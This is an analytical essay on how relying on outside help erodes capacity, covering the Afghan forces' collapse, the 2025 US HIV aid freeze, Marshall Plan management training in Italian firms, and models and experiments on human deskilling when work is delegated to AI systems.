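These failures made one another worse. The Taliban had cut many roads, so isolated bases relied on aircraft to deliver ammunition and food and to evacuate the wounded. When the aircraft stopped flying, capable soldiers ran out of ammunition.

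Some of the help had reduced what the Afghans could do alone. Afghan mechanics already did most of the maintenance on the air force's Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, and in 2017 American trainers expected them to do all of it by 2019. But the United States was replacing the Mi-17s with more complex Black Hawks, which delayed expected self-sufficiency until at least 2030. Keeping the Mi-17s would also have been risky, because Russian spare parts had become hard to get. As the withdrawal approached, the American air mission moved from training Afghans to managing contracts, according to The Diplomat's *SIGAR on the Unsustainability of the Afghan Air Force* (2022).

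American officials kept control of supplies because they feared that corrupt Afghan officers would steal them. A former deputy interior minister told SIGAR that this was why contractors guarded the inventory system. Afghan field units kept a separate, unconnected paper system. As a result, Afghan officers could not use their army's modern supply database to find ammunition.

The pace of expansion also fits the idea of premature load bearing. In 2005 the US military counted 34,000 Afghan police officers as "trained", but only 3,900 of them had taken the basic eight-week course. The others had taken a two-week course. The next year, American officials threatened to withhold money unless the Afghan government agreed to expand the police from 60,000 to 82,000.

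Official measures made the Afghan forces look more independent than they were. The highest rating a unit could reach during the handover of security was "independent with advisors". An official close to President Ashraf Ghani said that Ghani heard the army was carrying out 95% of its operations independently and assumed this included supply and intelligence. By July 2020 the commandos were conducting almost all their missions without Americans alongside them, but this share had risen because joint missions had stopped. The commandos ran about as many missions on their own as in 2019, and their total had halved. The missions they ran on their own still used American supplies, so even that count overstated what they could do without American help.

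The partial withdrawal at the end of 2014 had already tested whether Afghan forces could manage with less foreign help, and they failed. Within nine months the Taliban had taken Kunduz, and an army corps in the south had collapsed. American forces returned to help, and did so again when the Taliban attacked Ghazni in 2018. Each rescue probably saved a city, but it also gave Afghan leaders reason to expect another. When the United States agreed in February 2020 to leave within 14 months, Ghani's government doubted that it would and made few plans for managing alone. The Americans knew more about the danger, because SIGAR warned the Pentagon in January 2021 that the air force could not survive a withdrawal, as PBS's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout* reports.

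Dependence on foreign help was only one cause of the collapse. In an interim report in 2022, SIGAR called the US decision to withdraw the most important factor, largely because it destroyed morale. The final report adds that Ghani replaced experienced commanders with loyalists, that corrupt officers stole food and fuel, and that many soldiers had gone unpaid for months. The United States had also excluded the Afghan government from its negotiations with the Taliban. Most districts fell through negotiated surrenders, and even a well-supplied army might have refused to fight for leaders it considered corrupt. But soldiers also surrendered because they expected no ammunition or reinforcements, so low morale was partly a result of dependence.

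Much of this account comes from former Afghan officials, who had reasons to blame Ghani or the Americans. The Pentagon refused most of SIGAR's requests for information and disputed some of its conclusions. The evidence on maintenance is stronger, because the Pentagon had reported before the collapse that the air force relied on contractors.

### Aid and the quality of government

An army's collapse in the middle of a war is weak evidence of what aid usually does to institutions. *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Bräutigam and Knack, 2004) compared 34 African countries and found that the quality of government tended to decline where aid was high. Such comparisons can't easily show that aid caused the decline, because a government that is falling apart often receives more aid.

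A country's earlier history could also explain both how much aid it receives and how well it is governed. Broich, Szirmai and Thomsson found that African countries with centralised states before colonial rule have had better bureaucracies since the late 1990s. Accounting for this history weakens or eliminates the apparent harm from aid dependence. An earlier study, *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa*, found no harm, and its evidence is consistent with a small positive relationship between aid and state performance. However, it measured performance by democracy and economic freedom, and a country can become more democratic without getting better at running clinics.

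All three studies also measure aid in a way that does not distinguish a million dollars for vaccines from a million for training nurses or a million for foreigners to run the health ministry's accounts. If some kinds of aid build capacity and others replace it, the average effect could be close to zero even though each kind has a large effect, and better statistics cannot fix this without a different measure of aid.

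### The aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the US government suddenly froze its foreign aid, including PEPFAR, the programme through which it supported HIV services in 55 countries. A waiver soon allowed some services to restart, but many contracts never resumed. In *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze on HIV Service*, Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026) used records from more than 31,000 sites to find out what survived.

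Treatment fell much less than many models had predicted. The number of people receiving HIV drugs was only 1% lower in July to September 2025 than a year earlier. Over the programme's full financial year, HIV testing fell by 18% and new diagnoses by 25%. A third fewer people started PrEP, which is taken to prevent HIV infection. The number of outreach and other community workers fell by 34%.

National governments deserve some of the credit for the treatment figure, because many reassigned staff and put the supply of drugs first. Treatment also had advantages that other services lacked. The waiver covered it but excluded most prevention, and many patients had medicine at home. Just before the freeze, half of those on treatment had received six months' supply at their latest visit, and another 36% had received three to five months'. These supplies gave clinics time to reorganise, but they cannot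 explain the whole result, because most patients must have collected more by September.

The 1% figure may still be too reassuring. About 440,000 patients had been using sites that stopped reporting, and nobody knows how many found treatment elsewhere. The number of people starting treatment also fell by 24%, which will reduce the number on treatment in later years.

HIV prevention was less protected. Donors paid for 83% of it in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, according to UNAIDS's *United to end AIDS* (2026), and UN Geneva (2026) reported no sign that domestic money would fill the gap. But governments responded differently. The number of people receiving PrEP fell by more than half in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia but by only 8% in South Africa, despite a considerable loss of foreign funding. Ethiopia and Uganda expanded their programmes substantially with domestic and other money.

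*Impacts of US Bilateral Aid Disruptions on HIV Resurgence in Zambia* reports that some Zambian clinics that had relied on staff employed by USAID, the American aid agency, stayed closed even after the waiver. The government told its own health workers to take on more HIV care, but there were too few of them. PEPFAR had funded four-fifths of the courier system that carried blood samples to laboratories. When the organisations that paid for fuel, couriers and laboratory staff left, the system collapsed, and even a clinic with trained nurses and a full pharmacy could no longer get its samples tested.

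Brazier, Duda and colleagues surveyed 76 clinics and programmes in 32 countries in mid-2025 for *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (2026). In countries with PEPFAR support, 52% reported disrupted HIV services, compared with 11% elsewhere. The 11% is one clinic out of about nine, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Of all those with disruptions, only 14% had fully resolved them.

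These studies don't directly compare clinics under national management with clinics run by outsiders. Honermann and colleagues, for example, grouped sites by how regularly they reported. The pattern is consistent with national management helping services survive, but the waiver and the stocks of medicine would have protected treatment whoever ran the clinics.

The cuts also removed money more than know-how. *Impact of PEPFAR Funding Cuts on HIV Programme Performance and Outcomes* (Luke and Konah, 2026) reports that South Africa lost more than 8,000 health workers whom PEPFAR had supported. These workers still knew how to test and counsel patients, so a government that quickly found money for their wages could have restored much of the service. The Afghan government could not have solved its maintenance problem this way, because there were too few Afghan Black Hawk mechanics to hire. But South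 Africa's advantage shrinks as the health workers take other jobs.

### Management training for Italian firms

An American programme in Italy in the 1950s had much better results, and an unexpected budget cut makes its effects unusually easy to measure. As part of the Marshall Plan, the US programme to rebuild Western Europe, Italian firms could apply to send managers to American factories, buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans, or do both. In late 1951, after 3,624 firms had applied, the United States cut the budget, mainly because of the Korean War, and then limited the programme to five provinces, one in each of the regions it had originally chosen.

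Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared firms that got the help with similar firms that had applied for it but lost it because of the cut. Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run* reports that firms that sent managers to America became 15% more productive within a year and 49% after 15 years, relative to the comparison firms. By then 90% of them were still in business, compared with 68% of the others.

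New machines alone raised productivity gradually for about ten years, but the gain did not last. Firms that received both kinds of help gained more than the sum of the two separate effects. Soviet training in Chinese steel plants also had a lasting effect. In Italy, however, the knowledge hardly spread to other firms. Italian managers rarely changed jobs, and 88% of those who made the trip were still at the same firm 15 years later.

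*Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* (Giorcelli, 2023) describes the training, for which managers from the same industry travelled in groups of 15 to 20 for four to six weeks. They visited plants that made similar products, on a scale their own firms might reach in about ten years. They learned to set standard procedures, manage workers and improve production methods. Back home, they could choose which practices to adopt and could adapt them to their firms. American experts visited for up to three years to advise them and check whether they were using what they had learned. More than 90% of the firms adopted the new practices within three years and still used them 15 years later.

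Like the Afghan army, the firms had copied American methods, but the firms could drop whatever didn't suit them. They also had customers who would notice if a new procedure existed only on paper. Italy is an imperfect guide for public bodies, though, because bad management can bankrupt a firm, while a ministry usually survives it. The firms had also volunteered, and those that didn't apply tended to be smaller and less productive. The study therefore shows what training did for firms that were already in business and wanted to learn.

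### Who did the work, who paid and how the help ended

| | Daily work | Money | End of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan forces | Afghans fought, while foreigners did much of the maintenance, supply and planning | Mainly the United States | Repeatedly postponed, then complete in 2021 |
| HIV treatment | Clinic staff, some of them paid by donors | Donors and national governments | Sudden freeze, then a waiver |
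| HIV prevention | Often outreach workers paid by donors | Mostly donors in sub-Saharan Africa | Sudden freeze, with most services outside the waiver |
| Italian firms | The firms' own managers and workers | The United States sponsored the trips, and the firms met their own running costs | Short tours, then up to three years of visits |

The two cases differ most clearly in who did the daily work. The Americans never ran the Italian factories, so the managers had to use each new method themselves, and production continued after the visits ended. In Afghanistan, the foreign contribution was part of daily operations. But the tasks were also very different, since an army at war cannot send its commanders on a study tour and wait 15 years for the benefits.

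Money matters most after the partner leaves. The Italian firms could keep paying for good management out of their sales, and better management increased those sales. HIV outreach brings in no revenue, however well its staff do the work, so a donor that wants the service to last has to plan for a new funder as well as trained people.

None of the institutions that relied on outsiders for daily work fully rehearsed the handover. The Afghan air force could have run one airfield for a month without its contractors, keeping them nearby, and Zambia could have tried transporting blood samples in one district with its own drivers and budget. Either trial would have revealed specific gaps while the people who could fill them were still in the country. But in a war or an epidemic, a failed rehearsal can kill people, and officials judged on this year's results have little reason to risk one.

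## How delegating work erodes skill

When outsiders do an institution's daily work, they can keep its staff from learning new skills and cause them to lose ones they already have. For example, a security analyst who hands most repairs to an AI system may slowly get worse at fixing flaws, a skill that daily practice would have maintained. Researchers call this loss deskilling.

Deskilling can reinforce itself. If the AI's repairs are slightly better than the analyst's, she has a reason to delegate more of them. She then gets less practice, her own repairs get worse, and the AI's lead grows, so she delegates even more. The same process can also build skill, because an analyst who does better work than the AI keeps more of it for herself, and the practice increases her lead. Two people who start with almost the same skill could therefore end up with very different abilities.

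### A model of one learner

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, put this process into equations. Their learner faces many similar tasks. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible unaided work, so it plays the part of capacity alone. She delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI system with skill θₐ and does the rest herself. Her skill changes at the rate

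dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ].

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning from practice, which is fastest when she does most of the work and still has a lot to learn. The term Δpθ is forgetting, and Δ sets how strong it is compared with learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

If she always delegates the same share, learning and forgetting balance when

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp).

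With Δ = 2, her skill settles at 0.67 if she delegates 20% of tasks, 0.33 if she delegates half, and 0.11 if she delegates 80%. It settles at these levels whatever skill she started with, so she can delegate less to regain what she has lost.

That changes when she decides how much to delegate by comparing results. Huang and Vishnoi score work by its squared distance from perfection, which is (1 − θ)² for the learner and (1 − θₐ)² for the AI. Delegation then changes at the rate

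dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²],

where κ is how quickly she adjusts. She delegates more while the AI does better than she does, and less while it does worse. This system has two stable outcomes. She ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. It passes through a balance point, where her skill equals the AI's and she delegates just enough to keep it there:

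p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

With Δ = 2, the balance point is at 33% delegation for an AI skill of 0.5, but only 11% for an AI skill of 0.8. Suppose a learner has a skill of 0.5 and delegates 20% of her tasks. With the weaker AI, she is below the boundary, so she gradually takes back the work and becomes fully skilled, but with the stronger AI, she is above it and eventually loses her skill. Beginners are most at risk because they can delegate the least before crossing the boundary.

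### Why output can improve while skill falls

Delegating to a better worker improves results immediately. A learner with a skill of 0.4 has an error score of 0.36 when she works alone. If she delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.8, the average error score falls to 0.26. A similar learner without AI does worse at first but gets more practice. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the AI user's advantage must end by the time the other learner's skill reaches the AI's.

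That can take a long time when the AI is good. For learners who start with a skill of 0.4, the table's last column gives the latest time at which the AI user could still be ahead. The model's time units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| AI skill (θₐ) | Delegation at the balance point | Latest end of the AI user's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 5.1 |
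| 0.95 | 3% | 21.7 |

A better AI therefore makes skill easier to lose and delays when the results could reveal the loss. A one-year pilot with an excellent system might look like a complete success even if the staff were on course to lose most of their ability.

The eventual reversal also depends on people being able to learn to do better work than the AI. If no one can, a person who delegates everything stays ahead for as long as she has access to the AI, and her loss of skill shows only when she is tested without it.

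### Learning from the AI's work

The basic model assumes that people learn nothing from a task they delegate, but an analyst who studies the AI's repairs may learn a good deal. Huang and Vishnoi also consider a variant with an added term of strength β, which pulls the learner's skill towards the AI's. The skill of someone who delegates everything then settles at βθₐ/(β + Δ) instead of zero. With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.8, that is 0.27 for β = 1 and 0.40 for β = 2. The variant still has two outcomes, but even in the worse one, a learner with β = 2 could manage without the AI if the work required a skill of only 0.35.

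Some tools have improved the skills that people expected them to erode. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving. The students may have spent the time they saved on the harder parts of a problem. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) proves that more AI assistance lowers skill in the long run, but its model assumes that assistance and effort are perfect substitutes, which rules out gains like these. An institution would therefore have to find out whether its staff stop thinking about the tasks they delegate.

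### A threshold in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a similar model with a more alarming prediction. They write H for human capability, D for the share of tasks people delegate and K for the AI's capability:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

Here α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting (a different β from Huang and Vishnoi's). The small number ε lets someone with no skill begin to learn. People delegate more when the AI is ahead of them, and γ is how sensitive they are to that gap. They also copy one another. D̄ is the average delegation in the group, and δ is the pressure to conform to it. Someone who is better than the AI may therefore delegate more because her colleagues do.

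Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people for 200 steps. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.59 for K = 0.85, 0.16 for K = 0.90 and 0.05 for K = 0.95. They place a critical threshold near K = 0.85, where skill falls most steeply, and conclude that a small improvement in AI could cause a sudden collapse in human ability.

Park and colleagues also simulated two ways to force people to practise when K is 0.9. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. Random AI failures had a similar effect. Final skill was 0.13 with a perfectly reliable system and 0.35 with one unavailable a quarter of the time. Under the 20% rule, people still lose more than 60% of their starting skill of about 0.8, although Park and colleagues describe the rule as preserving 92% more capability.

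The AI failures help only because they make people practise, and the simulation leaves out any harm the failures themselves cause. A scheduled day without AI would provide the same practice without interrupting urgent work, so the result is a poor argument for tolerating unreliable AI.

### Testing the threshold

The threshold near 0.85 probably depends a lot on the simulated people's starting skill. They start at about 0.8, so they are already worse than an AI with K = 0.85. When Park and colleagues start their equations at a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation, skill stays near 1 for every K below 1. They attribute the simulation's collapse at a lower K to random variation, which pushes some people across the boundary, but the lower starting skill also brings people closer to it.

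The evidence for the forgetting rate, β, is thin. Park and colleagues estimated it from four studies, of students, doctors, satellite navigation users and pilots, with the formula β = −ln(1 − loss)/time. A loss of 21% over 12 weeks, for example, gives 0.02 a week. Each study gives one figure and the formula has one unknown, so the formula would fit any loss perfectly. A model of steady forgetting with no threshold would fit just as well.

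Two of the four figures do not directly measure lost skill. The 30% loss for navigation comes from a correlation between satellite navigation use and changes in spatial memory, and a correlation does not give the size of a decline. For aviation, Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of average skill. Suppose pilots averaged 90 on a test with a pass mark of 80 and a standard deviation of 5. If the average fell to 81.5, about 38% would fail, but average skill would have fallen by only 9%.

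Their largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores with only three parameters. But much of that variation is between countries such as Finland and Indonesia, whose scores were far apart throughout. The model could hardly reproduce such differences with three shared parameters unless it also started from each country's own early score, and those starting values are not included in the parameter count.

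Park and colleagues also used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. A student with a phone isn't necessarily delegating her mathematics, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. Because they took adoption from data, they never tested their second equation, in which people delegate more as the AI's lead over them grows. Without that equation, the model has no threshold in AI capability, so even a perfect fit to the PISA scores would be little evidence that such a threshold exists.

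Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible does not follow from their equations. They state that regaining half of full skill after losing all of it would take about 2,000 steps without AI, but solving the first equation with their values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, gives about 92 steps. With β = 0.03, someone who delegates everything falls from a skill of 0.8 to 0.05 in about 92 steps, and can then regain the lost skill in about 82 steps of full-time practice. An institution could still find that too slow, but the model doesn't support their warning that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

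Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" and accept that the evidence does not yet support it. Huang and Vishnoi also present their model as a guide to what could happen and do not fit it to data from real people. They suggest testing it by giving people random tasks without AI and tracking their skill and delegation over time. People on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge on these measures. If early reliance made no difference to the later skill of people who began equally able, that would count against their explanation.

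### When AI does better work than people

Despite these weaknesses, both models share a plausible explanation for why skill becomes harder to keep as AI improves. In both, skill survives because a person who is good enough beats the AI, notices, and takes back the work. Once nobody can beat the AI, people who choose whatever gives the best result today will keep delegating. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the share of work that a person can safely delegate falls to zero as θₐ approaches 1. In Park and colleagues' model, the high-skill outcome stops being stable at K = 1.

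Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by human experts' scores. K was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. They cap each ratio at 1, so K cannot show how far AI outscores experts on any test. Test scores are an imperfect guide to real work, but an institution would be unwise to rely on its staff's advantage over AI to keep them in practice.

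People then need a reason to practice other than today's results. One option is to penalize delegation. Huang and Vishnoi show that if a learner counts a penalty of 0.21 against using an AI with a skill of 0.8, she delegates as though its skill were 0.5, which moves the balance point from 11% back to 33%. But the penalty has to outweigh the AI's lead over a fully skilled person, so it would have to grow with that lead. Requiring staff to do a fixed share of the work unaided is simpler, because the rule doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

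The right share depends on how quickly the skill fades. The table shows the skill level people would eventually settle at if they followed such a rule and delegated everything else. The last column uses Park and colleagues' first equation with their standard values.

| Work done unaided | Δ = 0.1 (slow forgetting) | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 2 (fast forgetting) | Park and colleagues' equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
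| 20% | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

One AI-free day a week could therefore be plenty for one skill and almost useless for another. The 0.01 in the last column is far below the 0.31 that Park and colleagues report for a 20% rule. Their simulation includes a "scope" of 0.7, meaning that AI can do about 70% of tasks, but neither equation includes this value. If people did the other 30% of tasks themselves, they would get much of their practice from them, and the benefit of the rule would shrink as AI learned to do those tasks too.

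Skill also depends on the kind of practice people get. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against leaving people only the unusual cases and serious failures, because they would be responsible for the hardest work without the routine experience that prepares them for it. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, list rules that institutions already use. Some require staff to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, or to commit to a judgement before consulting it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

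### From one learner to an institution

Unlike a single learner, an institution can divide tasks among its staff, rotate people and hire. Suppose it has 100 staff and delegates 70% of its work to AI. It could ask everyone to do 30% of their work unaided, or have 30 people always work unaided while the other 70 delegate everything. If output is proportional to skill, Huang and Vishnoi's formula gives the institution's capacity without AI in each case, as an equivalent number of fully skilled people.

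| | Everyone practises 30% of the time | 30 people always practise |
|---|---|---|
| Slower forgetting (Δ = 0.5) | 46 | 30 |
| Faster forgetting (Δ = 2) | 18 | 30 |

Sharing the practice works better than keeping a permanent unaided team when forgetting is weaker than learning (Δ below 1), and worse when forgetting is stronger. But a permanent team concentrates the skill in 30 people, so rotating others through it may be worthwhile even where skills fade quickly.

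Average skill can therefore be misleading. Lambiotte (2026) also finds this in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, which simulates people who tend to copy more successful colleagues. Two groups can end up differently even if 70% of the people in each use AI and 60% are skilled. If all the non-users are skilled, along with three in seven of the AI users, the group returns to unaided work. If only three in ten of the non-users are skilled, everyone ends up using AI. In this example, a non-user's skill counts about three times as much as an AI user's, because the AI user's skill is fading and nobody else sees it in use.

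In Lambiotte's model, groups adopt AI more easily than they abandon it. Experts start to adopt it only when AI-assisted work is worth more than their own. But once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, a few people who try working without it win others over only if AI-assisted work is worth less than about 32% of an expert's. If people relearn twice as fast, this threshold rises to 49%. Faster forgetting makes it easier for a group to become dependent but doesn't change the threshold. An institution that wants to be able to return to working without AI should therefore keep its teachers and training materials, even if it lets many of its staff fall out of practice.

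A temporary advantage can also have lasting effects. In one simulation, Lambiotte doubled the value of AI-assisted work, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. Short periods had little effect, but when the advantage lasted about 16 rounds of decisions, the group kept using AI after it ended. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, that is about four months.

Groups whose members stick to one way of working are less likely to get trapped in dependence on AI, according to *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026). People who keep working unaided stay skilled, so they remain an attractive example to others. But the group then divides into experts and people who can do little without AI. This may suit an institution that only needs enough experts in total, but it is worse for the staff who have lost their skills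 and for a country that needs those skills to be widespread.

These simulations leave out managers, who can require practice even when staff would rather delegate, but may not want to pay for it. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm keeps workers involved partly so that they can take over when AI fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If they can leave, it may favour more skilled workers, who care more about jobs that build their skills. When the AI is more reliable, the firm is less likely to need a fallback and can have less reason to pay for one. A public body that has to keep working through a rare but serious outage may need to give its staff more practice than such a firm would.

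Hiring can replace lost skills quickly if somebody else is still training people. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) models a firm whose junior staff can become experts only through work that AI does not yet cover. If the firm never deliberately gives them such work, it stops producing its own experts. In the main scenario, output is unaffected until 2032 and only 1.5% lower by 2035, but by then the firm's capacity for work that AI can't do has fallen by 41%. The dates are very uncertain because nobody has measured how quickly AI takes over experts' knowledge. The model is more instructive about the order of events, in which output starts to fall long after the supply of new experts does.

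It is less clear whether employers in general are already training fewer people. Catrinescu cites US payroll data in which, by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists studies that find similar declines in the United States and Sweden, and others that find no distinct fall in junior hiring since language models spread.

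If many employers stopped training people at once, each might be counting on hiring experts whom none of them was training. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model a broader problem, in which people who rely on AI stop contributing to the general knowledge that everyone draws on. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that their result depends on how human effort responds to AI, which has not been measured, and on the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. Even if AI can produce such knowledge, an institution that lost access to AI would still need people who knew how to use it.

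## What happens to people's performance when AI is taken away

Models of delegation describe how skill could fade, but finding out whether it does requires testing people. Researchers usually give one group an AI system, take it away, and then compare that group's unaided work with the work of people who never had it. Former AI users have done worse in some of these tests, about as well in others, and better in a few.

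### Learning something new

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest experiments, run at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some pupils had only their usual course materials, some also had a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a version of the chatbot that gave hints but not answers. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the pupils practised and then took a test without help.

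Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as pupils without AI, so their better practice results were no sign of extra learning. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils also misjudged how much they had learned, so a questionnaire would have been a poor substitute for the test.

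The two chatbots differed in more than their hints. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the plain chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly, while the researchers had given the other one the correct solutions. Some pupils may have done badly because they learned a wrong method from the plain chatbot, rather than because they copied its answers.

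Experienced adults can also learn less with AI when the task is new to them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none had used before. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. This half scored 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17% gap. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

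The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the median AI user ran into one. Companies that expect staff to check AI-written code need this skill. But the study was small, and because it tested people within about an hour of starting, it doesn't show what either group remembered a month later. The programmers also earned a flat fee and had no further need for Trio, so they had less reason to learn it than an employee would.

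### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

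In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same.

However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The results on days with AI make these explanations more plausible. In a review of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. The same increase would have taken the Polish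 doctors to about 36.5%, but they reached only 25.3%, less than they had managed without AI a few months earlier.

Budzyń and colleagues think that regular use of AI had made the doctors less attentive. If so, trials would exaggerate AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both rates. Detection also fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, and a rate that is high partly by chance tends to fall when measured again.

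A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI held steady overall, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). It did not assign patients at random, and it left out examinations by novices, so it can't rule out harm to trainees. Still, its findings make it harder to treat the Polish result as the normal effect of AI on experienced doctors.

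### Customer-service agents during outages

The best evidence that people can keep what they gain from AI comes from software failures at one company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

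The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes or hours, and these unplanned outages showed how agents performed without it. Agents who lost it after one month handled chats hardly any faster than before they first got it, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. This improvement appeared among agents who had often followed its suggestions, but not among those who had usually ignored them.

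The suggestions reflected what the company's best agents did. An agent who tried a suggested question could see how the customer reacted and use the same approach with the next customer. The agents also kept practising, because even on a normal day the assistant offered nothing in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents adopted only 38% of the suggestions they received.

Outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. The estimated time saving was 15% to 25% during outages but only 10% to 15% when the assistant was working, and it is hard to see why losing the assistant would make agents faster. For the outages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long chats lasted, so they don't know whether agents solved the customers' problems. Agents who followed the suggestions may also have already been keener to learn.

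Other workers have kept much less of what they could do with AI. Shen and Tamkin describe an earlier study in which consultants without technical backgrounds could do data science with AI, but not after they lost access to it. The study's researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

Employers could easily collect more evidence of this kind. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that the agents with the lowest ratings improved most with AI, but it left long-run learning and deskilling to future research. A company running such an experiment could switch the assistant off for a few randomly chosen agents each week and compare their results with those of colleagues who had never used it. To measure how well the company itself performs without AI, it would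 also have to switch the assistant off for a whole team, because a single agent without it can still ask a colleague who has it.

### Asking for answers or explanations

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems, which they could answer or skip.

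| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap in correct answers between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The gap in skipped problems in the second experiment was small enough to be chance.

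In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar difference among their programmers. Seven who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who let it write all the code averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They averaged 86%.

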